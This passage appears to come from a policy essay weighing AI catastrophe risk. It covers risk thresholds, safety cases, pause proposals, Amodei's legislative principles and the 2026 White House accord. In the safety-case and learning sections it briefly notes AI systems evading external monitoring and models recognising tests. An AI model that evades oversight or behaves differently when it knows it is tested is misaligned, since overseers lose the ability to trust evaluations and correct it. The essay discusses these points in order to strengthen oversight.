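If the limit for AI were a risk of 1 in 10,000, even the optimist's estimate of 0.1% would be ten times the limit. Suppose each year of delay removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Developers would then have to wait 11 years to meet the limit by the optimist's estimate, and 36 by the pessimist's. If they minimised expected loss instead, they would not wait at all by the optimist's estimate, while by the pessimist's they would wait 12 years and then accept a remaining risk of about 2%. The main objection to a fixed limit is that it ignores the losses from waiting. By the optimist's estimate, developers would lose the equivalent of 0.5% of the loss from a catastrophe in the first year of waiting, to reduce the expected loss by only 0.02% of that amount.

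People who lead or help govern AI companies have publicly estimated risks far above these limits. In 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. Christiano's estimate for an AI takeover within a year was nearer 10% than 1%, and 10% is a thousand times the nuclear benchmark.

That comparison is not quite fair. The nuclear figure is for one reactor, while Christiano's is for the whole AI industry. If 400 reactors each just met the benchmark, the chance of a damaged core somewhere in the world would be about 4% a year. Nuclear engineers also calculate their figures from the failure rates of parts, whereas Christiano's is a personal judgement. Even the engineers' calculations can be too optimistic. Five large reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years.

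In another respect, the comparison is too lenient on AI. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the accident harmed hardly anyone. An AI takeover would be far worse, so the limit for it should be stricter.

Comparing the risk to each person avoids some of these problems. Suppose a takeover has a 10% chance of happening this year and would give each person a one in ten chance of dying. Everyone then faces a 1% risk of death, a hundred times the British limit. The Forecasting Research Institute asked four AI models for the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity in the next twelve months, and their forecast was 0.01%. That works out at 1 in 100,000 or a little more for each person, which British regulators would tolerate only if the industry kept reducing it. The comparison can't prove that AI is too dangerous, because the result depends on the forecast.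 But it is a fair challenge to anyone who gives the high figures and keeps building AI, since no regulator would let a company start up a nuclear reactor if it gave such figures for the reactor's risk.

### Choosing what works tolerably in most futures

Planners who have to build a reservoir without knowing how much rain will fall in 50 years often look for a design that does tolerably well in both wet and dry futures. They work out each design's *regret* in every future, which is how much worse it does than the best design for that future, and avoid designs with a large regret in any future.

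In the example, the regret from delaying is at most 0.48, if the optimist is right, while the regret from going ahead could be 5.5. A planner who wants to limit regret would delay. This rule is attractive because the optimist and the pessimist can agree on an action without agreeing on a probability. It also favours measures that are useful whoever is right. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that safety advocates long concentrated on steps that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and controls on chip exports. He had come to think that these were not enough.

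The weakness of this method is that the answer depends on which futures the planner considers. Suppose someone adds a future in which careful developers wait while a reckless rival carries on, so that the delay raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20%. Delaying then has a possible regret of 10.5, and the planner should go ahead, even though no one has changed their estimates. To decide whether to include this future, people have to judge how plausible it is, which leads them back to arguing about probabilities.

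### What a delay can teach

The example so far assumes that the year's delay only makes the technology safer, but the delay could also show who is right. Suppose a government gives the pessimist a 5% chance of being right and the optimist 95%. The average chance of catastrophe is then 1.6%. Going ahead is better than delaying, because the average loss would be 1.60 rather than 1.78.

Suppose that research during the year would reveal which of them is right. If the optimist is right, developers resume. If the pessimist is right, they wait another 11 years, which is what the pessimist would choose using expected value. The average loss falls to 0.95, so the delay is clearly worthwhile. With learning included, it is worthwhile whenever the average chance of catastrophe is above about 0.7%, instead of 2.5%. At the government's figure of 5%, the delay is worthwhile even if the research might fail,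 as long as it has slightly more than a one in five chance of exposing the danger.

The best argument for slowing down while the risk is still uncertain is that it gives researchers time to learn more about the risk. People can accept this argument without believing the high estimates, but it assumes that somebody does the research and that developers would act on bad news. If researchers spend a year running only tests that models can recognise, they might wrongly conclude that the models are safe. During a very long pause, they might also reach a point where they can't learn more without stronger systems.

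### The burden of proof

A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The maker of a new kitchen gadget can usually sell it without such proof, and anyone it injures has to show that it was faulty. Neither the optimist nor the pessimist in the example can prove their estimate, so whoever assigns the burden of proof largely decides whether developers can go ahead. Developers must wait if they have to prove that their systems are safe, but they can proceed if critics have to prove that the systems are dangerous.

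The best reason for making developers prove that their systems are safe is that they have the models, the test results and the profits, while everybody shares the risk. But nobody can prove a general-purpose system safe in every possible use, so demanding too much proof would amount to a ban. It would also favour large companies, which can afford to assemble the evidence.

The American government has already shifted the burden once without saying what would satisfy it. In June 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the Trump administration took the unprecedented step of applying export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for the most capable models, but declined to publish it. A secret standard gives outsiders no way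 to tell whether a company has met it.

### What a safety case would have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator can reject it. For a frontier model, a safety case would have to do at least the following:

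- **Set the standard.** It should say which harms it covers and what probability of them counts as safe enough.
- **Identify the system.** It should name the model, its tools and the people who may use it, and say which changes would make a new argument necessary.
- **Explain why a catastrophe won't happen.** The model might be unable to cause one, safeguards might stop it, or it might not try. The evidence should hold up even if the model can recognise a test.
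- **Deal with common causes.** If the argument relies on several safeguards, it has to show that one flaw or one rushed deadline wouldn't defeat them all.
- **Say what would overturn it.** The developer should commit in advance to stopping if certain things happen.

The explanation is the hardest part. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk*, an early description of Leiss's project, distinguishes external control (such as monitoring and restrictions) from self-control (values built into the system itself). It objects that nearly all existing policy relies on external control, which AI systems are getting steadily better at evading. Once developers can no longer rely on a model being too weak to cause harm, a safety case would have to rest much more on evidence that it wouldn't try, and developers don't yet know how to produce strong evidence of that.

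Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. The official review found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. AI companies could easily reason the same way about a model that has run for a year without a disaster.

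Even a careful argument can support only so much confidence. Suppose that a safety case puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then

(0.99 × 0.01%) + (0.01 × 5%) ≈ 0.06%

or six times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. To show that a risk is really below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need an argument that outsiders have attacked thoroughly and failed to break.

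### Stopping, or scaling with confidence

Leiss and Smith judge the risk unacceptable, so they want governments to pause frontier AI indefinitely and end the pursuit of superintelligence. They call on Canada to pass a law and to join other countries in a treaty. Since companies in the United States and China build almost all the leading models, a Canadian law would matter mainly as a step towards the treaty.

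ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* sets out a narrower campaign, supported by more than 125 British lawmakers, to prohibit only superintelligence, which would still allow today's useful systems. Deciding where to stop is difficult because developers can't reliably predict how capable a system will be before they train it.

Pachocki writes that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety", and he wants developers to build up safety cases step by step as their systems become more capable. He thinks companies' own safety policies should become widely mandated standards for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until such standards exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. This approach would limit risk without specifying an acceptable probability, so people who disagree widely about the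 chance of doom could still agree on what a developer should have to demonstrate.

Pachocki's company is competing to build more capable models, so its own confidence would be a poor test, and he accepts that outsiders must enforce the bar. He says OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he stresses that he is not calling this the right collective choice for researchers, especially in the short term. The pressure to stay at the frontier would probably lead companies to lower a bar they set for themselves.

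If no developer could meet a strict bar, Pachocki's proposal would produce the pause that Leiss and Smith want. The two sides differ over whether any evidence could end the pause. Pachocki thinks enough progress on alignment and monitoring would justify continuing development. If Leiss and Smith literally mean that even the remotest chance of extinction is too much, no safety case could satisfy them.

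### Amodei's case against a general pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build it safely.

If rivals press on, as he fears, and undo three quarters of the benefit in the example, the delay reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 5% and is worthwhile only if that chance is above 10%. If they undo more than the whole benefit, no estimate of the risk is high enough to justify the delay. This is a strong argument against one country pausing alone, but a much weaker one against a pause that rivals join. Governments can also influence how much ground rivals gain. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says that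 a shortage of computing power, not talent, limits Chinese laboratories, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls, which Amodei wants to tighten.

Pachocki sees defence as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. People may need powerful, well-aligned systems to secure computer networks and stop rogue agents. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Defence is a good reason to give hospitals and power companies the best existing models soon, but it is a weaker reason to train a new model if its makers can't yet tell whether it is trustworthy.

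A long pause could also lead to a sudden jump in capability if the agreement collapsed. Chip factories would keep producing during the pause, and some researchers would keep finding better methods. Developers could then use all of this at once, leaving little time for warnings. But a complete halt to very large training runs is simpler to verify than a rule that capability may grow only as fast as safety, because inspectors can look for a data centre in heavy use more easily than they can judge whether alignment research has kept up.

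### Five principles for legislation

Instead of a pause, Amodei proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government testers or licensed private ones could block a release and also block training inside the company.
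3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work in the companies with nearly the same access as employees.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, several times the 14 days that Anthropic is trying.
5. **Pacing.** Above certain capability thresholds, companies could not train or deploy a model unless safety and security had improved to match.

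The power to block training is the biggest change, because a company could no longer decide by itself whether to go ahead. Together with the thresholds, it could force any developer that fell short to pause, so Amodei's position is closer to Pachocki's than his rejection of a pause suggests. The speed limit applies whether or not anyone has found a problem, which makes it useful when tests are unreliable, but 60 to 90 days will help only if people use the time to examine the new model.

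Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm their carelessness causes, even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points and adds that liability is not enough on its own. That seems especially true of an AI takeover, since nobody would be able to sue afterwards.

### Voluntary promises and who writes the rules

So far, the American government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an independent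 outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all their reports. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire their outside auditors by the end of December. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so the auditors should be in place before there is a common standard to audit against.

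The accord provides some of the people needed to examine a safety case, but it doesn't define "safe enough" or give anyone outside a company the power to stop a training run. The former Irish president Mary Robinson, who supports ControlAI's campaign, says the risks of superintelligence "cannot be left to voluntary commitments from corporations". In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

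Some critics distrust the companies' calls for law as much as their promises. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) recounts in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Anthropic has since delayed a training run without that permission, but a law would also bind its competitors.

Sacks has also called Amodei's plan *regulatory capture*, which happens when an industry gains control of its regulators. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. AI licensing could also shut out newcomers if the leading companies helped write tests that newcomers couldn't afford. Some details of Amodei's plan count against this suspicion. Small developers would be exempt,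 and Amodei opposes protecting companies from state laws and lawsuits, which a company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for. The danger is greatest for a newcomer that reaches the frontier and then has to satisfy licensed testers who have worked with its rivals for years.

Other critics want regulation but don't want the companies to design it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A law could fix that by having a public body grant evaluators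 access and pay them.

By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were themselves asking for more than promises. All three pleaded for strict limits on the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Democratic leaders have joined calls for a law, and their party takes control of both houses of Congress in January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects that Democrats could pass a bill over the next few years, though the White House may be unenthusiastic.
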